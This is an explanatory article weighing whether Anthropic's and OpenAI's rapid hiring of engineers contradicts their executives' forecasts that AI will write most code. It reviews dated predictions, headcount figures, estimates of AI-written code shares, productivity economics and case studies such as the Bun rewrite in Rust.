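# Does AI labs' hiring of engineers contradict their claims to be automating coding?

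## What the labs predicted and how many people they hired

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both say that AI is taking over coding, and both have kept hiring large numbers of software engineers. Critics take the hiring as evidence that the companies overstate what their models can do. The companies answer that engineers become more valuable as AI writes more of the code.

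The two camps mostly agree on what executives forecast, when they forecast it, and how fast the companies grew. They disagree about what this implies, partly because the forecasts were more specific and more hedged than the headlines about them. Both companies also compete to sell AI coding assistants to businesses, so their predictions about automated coding double as advertising.

### The forecast of March 2025

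Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known prediction on 10 March 2025 at a public event held by the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank. During the event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the Council's president, Mike Froman, had asked him about jobs, and whether AI would let people do far more than they do now or leave them on the sofa living on a basic income from the state.

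Amodei expected a complicated mix of the two, depending partly on policy. He called comparative advantage "a very powerful tool", meaning the economic principle that people can still do useful work beside a more capable partner by specialising in what they do relatively well. He said AI was advancing fastest in programming. He expected a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", saying "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He also thought it possible that AI would soon write nearly all code, saying that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes "essentially all of the code".

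Press reports often left out what Amodei said next. The programmer would still have to specify what the software should do, settle the overall design, make the new code work with code that others had written, and judge whether a design was secure. As long as people had to do these things, he thought, their productivity would rise. But he expected that "eventually all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems", and that AI would then be able to do everything people can, in every industry.

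Amodei's answer therefore contains two predictions with opposite implications for hiring programmers. While the islands of human work last, each programmer gets more done, which gives a company no obvious reason to stop hiring. Once the islands are gone, companies lose most of their reason to employ programmers. Amodei didn't say when that change would happen. The closest he came was earlier in the conversation, when he said that in two, three or maybe four years models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields and do any job that a person can do remotely on a computer, including tasks that take months. He put his confidence in that at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". He never said in the discussion of coding that companies would need fewer programmers within a year, though a listener who heard only the 90% figure could easily have thought he did.

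Amodei also did not say which code his figure covered. He named no company or type of software, and the phrase he used to introduce the forecast, "What we are finding", might refer to Anthropic's own experience or to the industry's. This matters because the percentage of code produced by an AI model rather than typed by a person can vary a great deal depending on which code is counted.

Whether the 90% forecast came true is still in dispute, largely because the answer depends on whether you count only merged code, which a company has accepted into its shared codebase, or also scripts that someone runs once and throws away. Suppose an engineer has a model write a 900-line script to search some error logs, runs it and deletes it, then types a 100-line repair that goes into the product. AI wrote 90% of that day's code but none of the merged code.

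### The forecast of January 2026

Ten months later, in January 2026, Amodei went further. In a World Economic Forum discussion with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, he said models might be six to twelve months from doing most, perhaps all, of what software engineers do, end to end.

"End to end" makes this a different kind of claim, not just a higher percentage. An end-to-end software task includes design, setup, testing and release as well as writing the code. For example, a company might want customers to confirm each login with a code sent to their phones. Somebody has to decide what happens when a customer loses their phone, change how the system stores accounts, write the new code, test it against the old code, release it without locking people out, and watch for failures afterwards. A model that writes all the code has done one of these steps. To do the whole task, it would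 have to work as an AI agent, which is a model that uses tools such as a test suite or a web browser to carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction.

That description covers most of the tasks that Amodei said in March 2025 people would still do. An end-to-end task includes design, making new code fit with old code, and checking that it is secure. People might still be needed to choose what to build. This makes the January forecast much harder than the earlier one to reconcile with heavy hiring of engineers, at least if a company believes it and expects the change within a year. But the forecast was about what models might do, and Amodei gave no figure for how many engineers a company would then employ.

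Counting from the day of each statement, the 90% forecast fell due between June and September 2025, and the possibility of "essentially all" code fell due in March 2026. The window for the end-to-end forecast opened in July 2026 and closes in January 2027, so as of December 2026 it has about a month left. The broad forecast about remote work falls due between March 2027 and March 2029. The prediction that AI will pick off the last islands has no date, so nobody can yet say whether it was right.

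Amodei has himself suggested a wider margin of error than these windows allow. In a later interview, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", though he did not know whether he would have predicted the specific direction that code took. He was speaking about several years of progress in general, but an error of a year or two is several times the length of a three-to-six-month window. A forecast can be right that automation is coming but wrong about when. The timing matters to the argument about hiring because a company that expects automation in 2028 still has good reason to recruit in 2026.

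### What the companies did

Reports on hiring at AI companies often conflate several different numbers. Total headcount is everyone on the payroll on a given day, including people in sales, legal and finance. Technical headcount covers only engineers and researchers. New hires are the people who joined over some period, and their number exceeds the growth in headcount when some of them replace people who left. Open vacancies are jobs a company is advertising but may never fill. The dispute is about engineers, so technical headcount and technical hires would be the most useful figures, but most published figures are totals.

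The most reliable source for Anthropic is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026. A company files this document with the US securities regulator before it first offers shares to the public. Citing the filing, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. That is a net gain of about 4,400 people in 21 months, or a little over 200 a month.

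Other counts fit this path reasonably well. In The Information, a technology news site, Palazzolo put Anthropic's staff at roughly 300 in December 2023 and around 3,000 on a page last updated in May 2026. The second number looks low beside 5,300 only four months later, but it may have been some months old when the page was updated. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a summary by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 of Anthropic's study of its own workforce, reports that the company tripled in size over the year to October 2026. If it had 5,300 people at the end of that year, it had about 1,800 in autumn 2025 and, at a steady growth rate, would have passed 3,000 around the end of March 2026.

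It is much less clear how many of the 5,300 are engineers or researchers, because the reported figure covers the whole company. The Chinese summary reports that the number of technical posts was still rising, although *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of technical hiring. The rise in technical posts rules out one reply to the critics, that all the growth was in sales and administration. It does not show whether technical staff grew as fast as everyone else. If they grew much more slowly, the total would exaggerate the conflict between the hiring and the claims to be automating coding.

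Anthropic's personnel costs came to $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly six times the figure for a year earlier, EconoTimes reported. The company attributed a $1.9 billion rise in stock-based pay and a $510 million rise in cash pay to the growth in headcount. Over the same six months it spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, close to three times as much as it spent on personnel. Anthropic was paying for more staff even though it clearly had ample computing power to use in place of people.

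Revenue grew even faster, increasing about fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 to more than $6.6 million in the year after. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, compared that figure with those of nine other large American media and technology firms and found that only the chip designer Nvidia's was higher, at $7.2 million. Revenue per employee could rise because AI does more of the work inside Anthropic, but it would also rise if customers simply bought more of the product. The company was hiring while demand was growing extremely fast, which makes it harder to infer its beliefs about AI from its headcount.

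There is less evidence about OpenAI, and it is less consistent. In January 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company planned to "dramatically slow down" its growth in staff because he expected it to get much more done with fewer people. This was the most direct link any lab leader drew between hiring and automation, and it fit the critics' expectation that a lab would recruit less if AI did more of the work.

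Two months later, the Financial Times reported a quite different plan, in which OpenAI would grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026 (relayed in Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*). Most of the new employees would work in product development, engineering, research and sales. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) linked the plan to a push to sell AI products to businesses, at a time when card-payment data suggested that OpenAI was losing business customers to Anthropic.

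The expansion plan does contrast with Altman's statement, but the evidence for the plan is weaker. Altman spoke on the record, while the Financial Times attributed the plan to two unnamed people, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. A company can grow more slowly than before and still add people. But 3,500 more people in about nine months would be an increase of more than three-quarters, and it is hard to see how that counts as a dramatic slowdown. Perhaps OpenAI changed its plans because of competition. If so, the change is better evidence about the market for AI products than about whether AI can write software.

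The 8,000 is still a target. The latest reported count of OpenAI's actual staff is the 4,500 from March 2026, which is nine months old. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, had the same problem when it estimated revenue per employee at the two companies. Its staff counts were older than its revenue figures, so it assumed that each company had kept growing at its average rate over the previous six months. That is a reasonable stopgap for a chart, but it would be a poor way to find out whether OpenAI had slowed its hiring, because the method assumes steady growth.

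Job vacancies do not show how many engineers the labs hired either. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a small independent tracker of job boards, counted 749 open posts at OpenAI on 21 August 2026, spread over 33 teams. The ten that had been open longest were all technical, and one advertisement for a software engineer had been up for 2.9 years. An advertisement that old may be for a single job the company cannot fill, or the company may be using it to hire repeatedly, and the count does not show which. Headcount can also rise without any advertisement, for instance when a company buys a startup and keeps its staff. In March 2026 alone, OpenAI agreed to buy the security startup Promptfoo and announced plans to acquire Astral, which makes tools for programmers.

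The table sets the forecasts and plans beside the total headcounts. None of the staff figures is a count of engineers.

| Date | Forecast or plan | Total staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | – | Anthropic: about 300 |
| End of 2024 | – | Anthropic: about 940 |
| 10 March 2025 | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months, and may write essentially all of it in twelve | – |
| September 2025 | Last date for the 90% forecast | Anthropic: about 1,800 (inferred from later growth) |
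| January 2026 | Amodei: models might do most or all of engineers' work end to end in six to twelve months. Altman: OpenAI will "dramatically slow down" its growth | – |
| March 2026 | Date for "essentially all" code. Reported plan for 8,000 staff at OpenAI by the end of the year | OpenAI: about 4,500 |
| May 2026 | – | Anthropic: about 3,000 (possibly an older count) |
| 30 September 2026 | – | Anthropic: about 5,300 |
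| January 2027 | Last date for the end-to-end forecast | – |

The critics start from the fact that Anthropic tripled its staff in roughly the twelve months after the 90% forecast's deadline passed in September 2025.

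## The case that the hiring contradicts the claims

Critics who cite the hiring are reasoning from revealed preference, which means inferring what someone believes from what they do and not from what they say. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The labs have the best AI models and use them before anyone else.
2. If AI could do engineers' work, the labs would need fewer engineers.
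3. The labs keep hiring engineers, at high pay.
4. So either AI cannot yet do engineers' work, or the labs' leaders do not believe that it soon will.

The first premise, that AI labs can use their new models before other employers can, is hard to dispute. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of how it uses its own models, lists separate dates for staff access to Claude Mythos Preview and for its release. If AI could replace engineers anywhere, a lab should be among the first employers to find out.

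An early version of the argument appeared in an anonymous blog post, *Will AI replace developers?*, a day after one of Amodei's talks. Anthropic then had about 1,000 people and about 150 open positions. "Looks like Anthropic is gearing up for some serious growth, huh?" the author wrote, adding that the company took six months or more to fill a senior post. The delay may be stronger evidence for the critics than the number of vacancies, because a company that starts a six-month search must expect to still need the person when it ends.

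Ankita Garg of India Today made the same point in a May 2026 article, reposted in *Anthropic Says Software Engineers Will Be Obsolete* (JL, 2026). Garg wrote that Anthropic's hiring "paints a different picture" from the warnings about jobs, and counted 429 open engineering roles, some paying more than $500,000. Pay at that level suggests the company could not easily get the same work from its own product.

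### What the job advertisements show

In February 2026, kylem866, the creator of the job-advertisement tracker GrepJob, described a chart comparing Anthropic's open software-engineering jobs each month with its executives' statements about AI replacing engineers. The number of open jobs had risen 170% since January 2025. The post concluded that Anthropic was predicting the end of the profession while "simultaneously hiring more SWEs than ever" (SWEs are software engineers). Its explanation was that AI companies gain from claiming that their technology will automate jobs away.

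A rise of 170% means 2.7 times as many engineering vacancies. But Anthropic's whole staff also grew to between 2.5 and 3 times its earlier size over the same period, assuming steady growth between the known headcounts. So relative to its size, the company was advertising for about as many engineers as it had a year earlier. This counts against the expectation that AI would have cut the need for engineers by then, but less strongly than the 170% rise would if total staff had not grown.

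Job postings are also a poor guide to employment. Vivek Haldar gave an example from the wider American market, where one chart of postings seemed to show AI creating jobs. But employment figures showed that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 16% relative to the least exposed.

An engineer hired by an AI lab may not write the lab's software. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found a fast increase in "go-to-market" roles, which involve selling a product and getting customers to use it. One example they gave was "forward deployed engineers", whose recruitment hints at how hard it is to get AI working inside other companies. A lab could automate much of its own programming and still need more of these engineers as it signs more large customers.

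GrepJob's author wanted to know whether Anthropic was hiring less because of AI. The largest gap is that no count of vacancies can show this, because it depends on how many engineers the company would have sought without AI.

### Whether AI wrote 90% of the code

Some critics say the coding claim was false. Others accept that AI writes most of the code but say this matters much less than it sounds. The hiring has little bearing on whether the claim was false, because people can check who wrote the code without knowing how many engineers the company employs.

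Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, checked the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* in October 2025, a little over seven months after Amodei made the forecast. A conversation between Amodei and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, prompted him to do so. Amodei had said his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. When Benioff asked if he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that this was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

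Greenblatt compared Amodei's public remarks with an Anthropic employee's claim, made at a conference called The Curve, that AI wrote 90% of the company's code. He also talked privately with Anthropic employees. He concluded that AI wrote around 90% of merged code on a minority of teams, but only about 50% across the company. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if all code that was at all useful was included, even throwaway scripts. The 50% is an informed estimate, because none of his sources was a count of the code itself.

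He therefore rejected "absolutely true". He argued that most people would take a claim about how much code AI writes to mean merged code, and that the prediction had failed on that measure. He didn't blame the journalists who repeated Amodei's first answer, since Amodei had never clearly corrected it. He also warned against relying on Amodei's offhand statements when Amodei had a reason to make progress look faster, and asked Anthropic to publish a precise figure in an official document. But he praised Amodei for making checkable predictions at all, and pointed out that people often misquote them.

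Amodei had defended the forecast on different grounds in September 2025. He said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code and that people thought his prediction was wrong because "we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". He was right that keeping the engineers did not show who wrote the code. But his range started at 70%, and at 70% the forecast would have been wrong whether or not Anthropic kept hiring.

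The claims grew bolder in early 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, had written no code for more than two months. Cherny said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon also said that he no longer wrote any code. But in the same article an Anthropic spokesperson gave a company-wide figure of 70% to 90%, so Cherny's own work was evidently not typical of the company's.

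Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the kind of figure Greenblatt had asked for. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. According to a footnote, leaders had said 90% or more because they were including scripts and experimental code. Anthropic calls the 80% figure conservative because its system for attributing code has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

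The latest figure comes from coverage of Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market filing. According to the headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), Claude now writes 90% of its own code. The 90% could refer to merged code across the company, or to a narrower or looser category.

| Date | AI-written share | Code counted | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
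| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code at Anthropic | Anthropic |
| September 2025 | "70, 80, 90%" | Code at Anthropic, not further defined | Amodei |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged code at Anthropic | Greenblatt's estimate |
| January 2026 | 70% to 90% | Code at Anthropic, not further defined | Company spokesperson |
| May 2026 | More than 80% | Merged code at Anthropic | Anthropic |
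| October 2026 | 90% | "Claude's code" | LeMagIT |

Measured by merged code, the forecast was wrong for Anthropic when it fell due in September 2025. It came true about a year late if the October 2026 figure covers merged code, and otherwise may not have come true yet. Greenblatt had expected it to take nine to fifteen months, or until June 2026 at the latest. If scripts count, AI was probably writing close to 90% of Anthropic's code by late 2025. Amodei also suggested that AI might write "essentially all" code by March 2026. Some engineers had reached that point by then, but the company as a whole had not.

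For the software industry as a whole, the forecast failed by a wide margin. In September 2025 The Information asked Claude to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Using industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but other figures are similarly low. Nolan cites Microsoft's chief executive, who said in April 2025 that the company's share was about 30%, and a study published in Science in January 2026, which found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions it examined from American programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub. None of these figures is close to 90%, though the industry's share has surely risen since.

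### Whether the share of code matters

Dwarkesh Patel put the other charge to Amodei in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He pointed out that by one measure, compilers already write all software. A compiler translates the code a programmer types into instructions a processor can run. Hardly anyone writes those instructions by hand, so a count of lines could suggest that compilers automated programming decades ago. Patel wanted to know how much more productive AI had made engineers, which the share of lines AI writes does not measure.

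Amodei agreed with him. He called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion", far from a 90% fall in demand for engineers. Later in the conversation he guessed that coding models were giving a total speed-up of 15% to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. That is a small effect for a technology that, by his account, was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic. Greenblatt had similarly guessed that even if AI did write 90% of Anthropic's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

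Patel also asked why employers still hire people. He argued that if AI models could do the work, they should be easier to bring in than people. A model can read a company's files and messages in minutes, share what it learns with its other copies, and arrive already vetted, while hiring a person is always risky. Yet employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages. Patel dismissed the explanation of slow "diffusion", the gradual spread of a technology through the economy, as "cope", an excuse people use when a model can't do something. He had tried giving models small writing tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. They did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job and he could not coach them to do better, so he went on hiring people.

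Amodei answered that adoption was "fast", "but not infinitely fast". A single developer can start using Claude Code at once, but a large company first has to get it through legal, security and compliance checks, justify the cost, and plan how thousands of developers will start using it. This explains well why a bank might keep hiring programmers. It works less well for Anthropic, which makes Claude and doesn't have to justify buying it. Amodei said that adoption took time inside Anthropic too, and some of the tasks he listed, such as changing security permissions and rewriting old release software, would arise at any company. But tasks like these delay automation by months, and Anthropic has been hiring rapidly for much longer.

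Patel's last point was that he could see no "renaissance of software". People reported starting many projects with AI, but he saw no wave of new features that would not otherwise exist. Since then, the amount of code being produced has grown sharply. Anthropic reports that programmers and their tools made about one billion commits, or saved changes to code, on GitHub in 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. At that rate the total for 2026 would be about 14 billion. In a separate study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. It is harder to tell whether the amount of useful software has also grown sharply, because an agent can save dozens of small changes without producing anything a customer would notice.

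### Would more capable AI mean fewer engineers?

The argument from hiring depends on the second premise, which neither charge tests. That premise is most plausible if "do engineers' work" means doing all of it. A lab that could run a complete substitute for an engineer at lower cost would have little reason to recruit one. But Anthropic doesn't say it has one. In September 2026, Campbell reported that Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). Claude was already writing most of the company's code by then. If people still lead or share most of the research and development, hiring more of them doesn't contradict that account.

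When AI does only part of the work, the number of engineers a lab needs depends on both how much engineering it wants and how much each engineer gets done. Suppose AI lets each engineer do 20% more, the top of Amodei's range. A lab with six engineers would then need five to do the same amount of engineering, or ten to do twice as much. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). Revenue is an imperfect guide to how much engineering a company wants, since the same program can serve a thousand customers or a million. Still, a company growing that fast could easily want more than 20% more engineering.

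Automation can also create work. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, draws on cognitive systems engineering, a field that developed in the 1980s around the use of computers to control safety-critical systems. He says its central finding is that new automation changes people's work rather than reducing it. Some of a lab's engineers may also be building the systems meant to replace them, which JL suggested as a reason for the hiring. The extra work may not last, because a later model might take over both the supervising and the building.

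Still, the critics' premise that automating coding reduces demand for engineers is partly right. *The Missing Junior* (Token Runner, 2026) quotes an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's managers in which about a third of those in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI. Technical hiring grew, but hiring in sales, finance and recruiting grew faster, and technical staff fell from 61% of the company to 56%. A lab can therefore hire more engineers than before but fewer than it would have without AI, which the critics' argument doesn't account for.

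That leaves the suspicion that the leaders don't believe their own forecasts. Anthropic's stock-market filing is some evidence against this. On Mowshowitz's (2026) reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company makes AI that builds its own successors ("closing the loop") the core of its business plan, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. A company can face legal claims for misleading investors in such a filing, although it also has an incentive to exaggerate because it is trying to sell them shares.

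Leaders could also believe the forecasts and hire anyway, because automation might arrive later than they expect. Patel asked Amodei why, if he expected AI to match a "country of geniuses" within a year or two, he did not buy all the computing power he could. Amodei replied that if he bought a trillion dollars' worth a year and revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, Anthropic would go bankrupt. Hiring is a much smaller gamble. A lab that keeps recruiting will have paid some engineers it did not need if automation arrives early, but a lab that stops will lose engineers to its competitors if automation is late.

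## The case that hiring and automation fit together

In February 2026 a user on X asked why Anthropic still needed engineers if Claude was generating most of its code. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that the company needed people to instruct the models, speak with customers, work with other teams and choose which products or features to work on. "Engineering is changing and great engineers are more important than ever," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026).

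Cherny says Anthropic would still have work for engineers even if AI wrote every line of code. Economists call this complementarity, meaning that more or cheaper AI work makes human work more valuable instead of replacing it.

Anthropic seems to have changed which engineers it looks for. Cawley (2026) reported in *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* that the manager dropped the interviews because Claude does better in them. Wilmers and colleagues found that the company's hiring managers increasingly stressed autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and the ability to carry out a design. This change fits Cherny's description of the work, but it doesn't show how many people the work requires.

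When another user challenged his logic, Cherny distinguished the current state of the profession from Amodei's forecast that models might soon do engineers' work end to end. "Dario is talking about what's next," he wrote, according to ITPro's *Claude Code creator Boris Cherny says software engineers are 'more important than ever'*.

### From 90% of the code to 90% fewer engineers

Amodei told Patel the same month that AI writing 90% of the code and companies needing 90% fewer engineers were "worlds apart", and he put three other claims between them:

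1. AI writes 90% of the code.
2. AI writes all of the code.
3. AI does 90% of end-to-end software tasks, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos.
4. AI does all of the end-to-end tasks that engineers do today.
5. Companies need 90% fewer engineers.

A model can reach any of the first four without reaching the next. The last 10% of the code may be the hardest and take an engineer longer than much of the rest. A model that writes all the code may still leave the testing to a person. If AI does 90% of the tasks, a project still can't be finished until somebody does the other 10%.

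It is less obvious how AI could do all of today's engineering tasks without reducing the need for engineers. Amodei said that engineers would have "new higher-level things they can do", such as managing the models. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the American think tank EIG, explains this with a framework that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2019. Automation takes over some tasks that people used to do (displacement), while innovation creates new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage (reinstatement). Employment in an occupation depends on both, and on whether higher productivity leads customers to buy more.

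Amodei had already said in March 2025 that programmers would go on handling design and security for a while, so the distinction wasn't new when he presented this scale eleven months after his 90% forecast. That weakens the objection a critic could raise, that he produced the scale because he needed a defence. The scale is less reassuring for engineers than Cherny's reply, because Amodei added that he does expect demand for them to fall by 90%.

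In the same interview, Amodei estimated that coding models gave a total speed-up of 15% to 20%, which suggests how far Anthropic was from that point. Removing about 13% of the work would give a 15% speed-up, and removing about 17% would give a 20% speed-up. Patel doubted that people could judge such speed-ups, citing a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei answered that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it saw the results in its model launches. He expected the speed-up to keep growing, perhaps to 25% and then 40%, as the company removed the other things slowing it down.

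### How cheaper code can raise demand for engineers

Amodei attributed the small overall effect to Amdahl's law, a principle from computing. Speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part originally took. If writing code takes a share *p* of an engineer's time and AI makes it *k* times faster, output per engineer rises by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

Suppose, for illustration, that writing code takes 40% of an engineer's time. If AI makes it ten times faster, each engineer gets 1.56 times as much done. If AI makes it instant, that rises to 1/0.6, or 1.67 times. Faster coding can't raise it further, because the other 60% of the work still takes as long as before.

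Whether a company then needs more or fewer engineers depends on how much more software its customers want when the price falls. If the price falls in proportion to the cost of labour, it falls by 40%. If demand also has a constant elasticity *e*, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises the amount customers want by about *e*%, they will want 1.67^*e* times as much software. Each engineer produces 1.67 times as much, so the number of engineers needed changes by a factor of 1.67^(*e* − 1).

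| Elasticity (*e*) | Software customers want | Engineers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Up 29% | Down about 23% |
| 1 | Up 67% | No change |
| 2 | Up 178% | Up 67% |

The same tool can therefore eliminate engineering jobs in one market and create them in another. Job growth due to elastic demand is an example of the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that total coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient.

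This shows only that more hiring is possible. Whether it happens depends on *e*, and there is no good estimate of *e* for an AI lab. The assumption about price is also doubtful here. Anthropic spends far more on computing than on staff, so cheaper engineering might barely change what it charges.

Growth gives the labs a better reason to hire. If a company wants *g* times as much engineering as before for reasons unrelated to price, it needs *g* × 1.67^(*e* − 1) times as many engineers. Even at an elasticity *e* of 0.5, it needs more engineers once *g* is above 1.29. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, so it could easily have wanted that much more engineering. A manager could truthfully say that each project needs fewer people while the company recruits more.

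### A million lines of code and one engineer

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project where AI saved an enormous amount of labour without obviously removing a job. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Bun was about 535,000 lines of code in a language called Zig, and it suffered from crashes and memory leaks that another language, Rust, makes much harder to introduce.

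Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate patterns from Zig into Rust, then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for errors in it, and another applied the fixes. Sumner watched the output, and when something went wrong he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. After 11 days the new version passed Bun's entire existing test suite.

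Sumner estimates that doing the job by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year. At Anthropic's public prices, the AI cost around $165,000. If Bun had already planned to do the work by hand, one engineer and the AI would have replaced three engineers. But Sumner says of doing it by hand, "We never would've done that." Bun couldn't pause bug fixes and new features for a year, so the realistic alternative was to keep repairing the old code.

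Anthropic reports a similar project from April 2026, in which Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors. The supervising engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. Projects like these add to a lab's output without taking work from anyone it would otherwise have employed. They can also create some work. The Bun port introduced 19 known regressions that the team had to fix, and people review the further bug fixes that Claude now proposes for Bun.

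Still, porting a program is unusually well suited to AI. The old version specified exactly what the new one should do, and the tests contained about a million checks and didn't depend on the programming language. An engineer designing a new product doesn't have such a specification or set of tests. Sumner, who estimated the labour saved, also works for the company that sells the model.

### What still slows the labs down

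If AI makes writing code nearly effortless, a lab's pace depends on its bottlenecks, the steps that limit the whole process however fast the others become. Anthropic names three that matter for hiring: reviewing code, choosing what to research, and computing power. In a study of its workforce, the company also identifies human attention as a limit.

Code review became a bottleneck as employees began producing more code than their colleagues could check. This is a reason to hire engineers who can judge code, even if they never write any. But the need for them may not last. Claude now reviews every proposed change at Anthropic before it enters the shared codebase, and the company found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The Bun port produced a million new lines in 11 days, more than anyone could have read. Sumner read many of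 them, but he mostly checked that Claude's reviews were catching the right mistakes.

A shortage of computing power is a weaker argument for hiring. Researchers need chips to train and test models, and Anthropic says its progress depends largely on how many experiments it can run and how fast. Hiring another hundred engineers doesn't produce more chips. They could help by making programs run more efficiently, but Claude does that too. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, which involves speeding up the code that trains a small AI model, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. When computing power is scarce, running the wrong experiment wastes more of what a lab could otherwise do, so people who choose experiments well become more valuable. That is a reason to pay a few researchers a great deal,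 but a much weaker reason to hire engineers in large numbers.

### Whether research taste will stay human

Anthropic says people have a comparative advantage "for now" in research taste, the skill of judging which questions, experiments and designs are worth pursuing. The company has tried to measure whether that advantage is shrinking.

Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had chosen a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It chose the model's idea 51% of the time for Claude Opus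 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better taste than they do. When the company repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Taking both rates at face value, a model would beat the researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions were like those in the first test. The judge was also a version of Claude, and it had information about where the researcher's choice had led but could only predict where the model's would have.

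The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, since the models faced the same moments. It suggests that they are getting better at one part of research taste, deciding what to try next within an investigation, but not necessarily at choosing which problem to investigate. In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

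Anthropic argues that AI may learn research taste, just as it learned to explain why jokes are funny after failing at it for a time. It also argues that whether AI learns taste may not matter much, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, a lab needs some people with excellent taste, but perhaps not many. So research taste can explain why Anthropic still employs researchers, but it is a poor reason to expect the company to need thousands of technical staff indefinitely.

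### Hiring for work that may not last

The leaders who defend the hiring also say the need for it is temporary. In the same month as his reply on X, Cherny said on a podcast that the job title "software engineer" would start to go away by the end of 2026, as Munis (2026) reported in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*. He still checked Claude's code and thought engineers had to understand the principles underneath it, but he said that "in a year or two, it's not going to matter".

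In a January 2026 essay, Amodei described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". He sounded much more hopeful in May, at a press briefing with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. He also said that companies could choose between doing the same with fewer resources and doing more with the same resources. But he added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy in unusual ways. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, suggested that Amodei's tone changed either because he had learned something new or because his warnings had become politically damaging.

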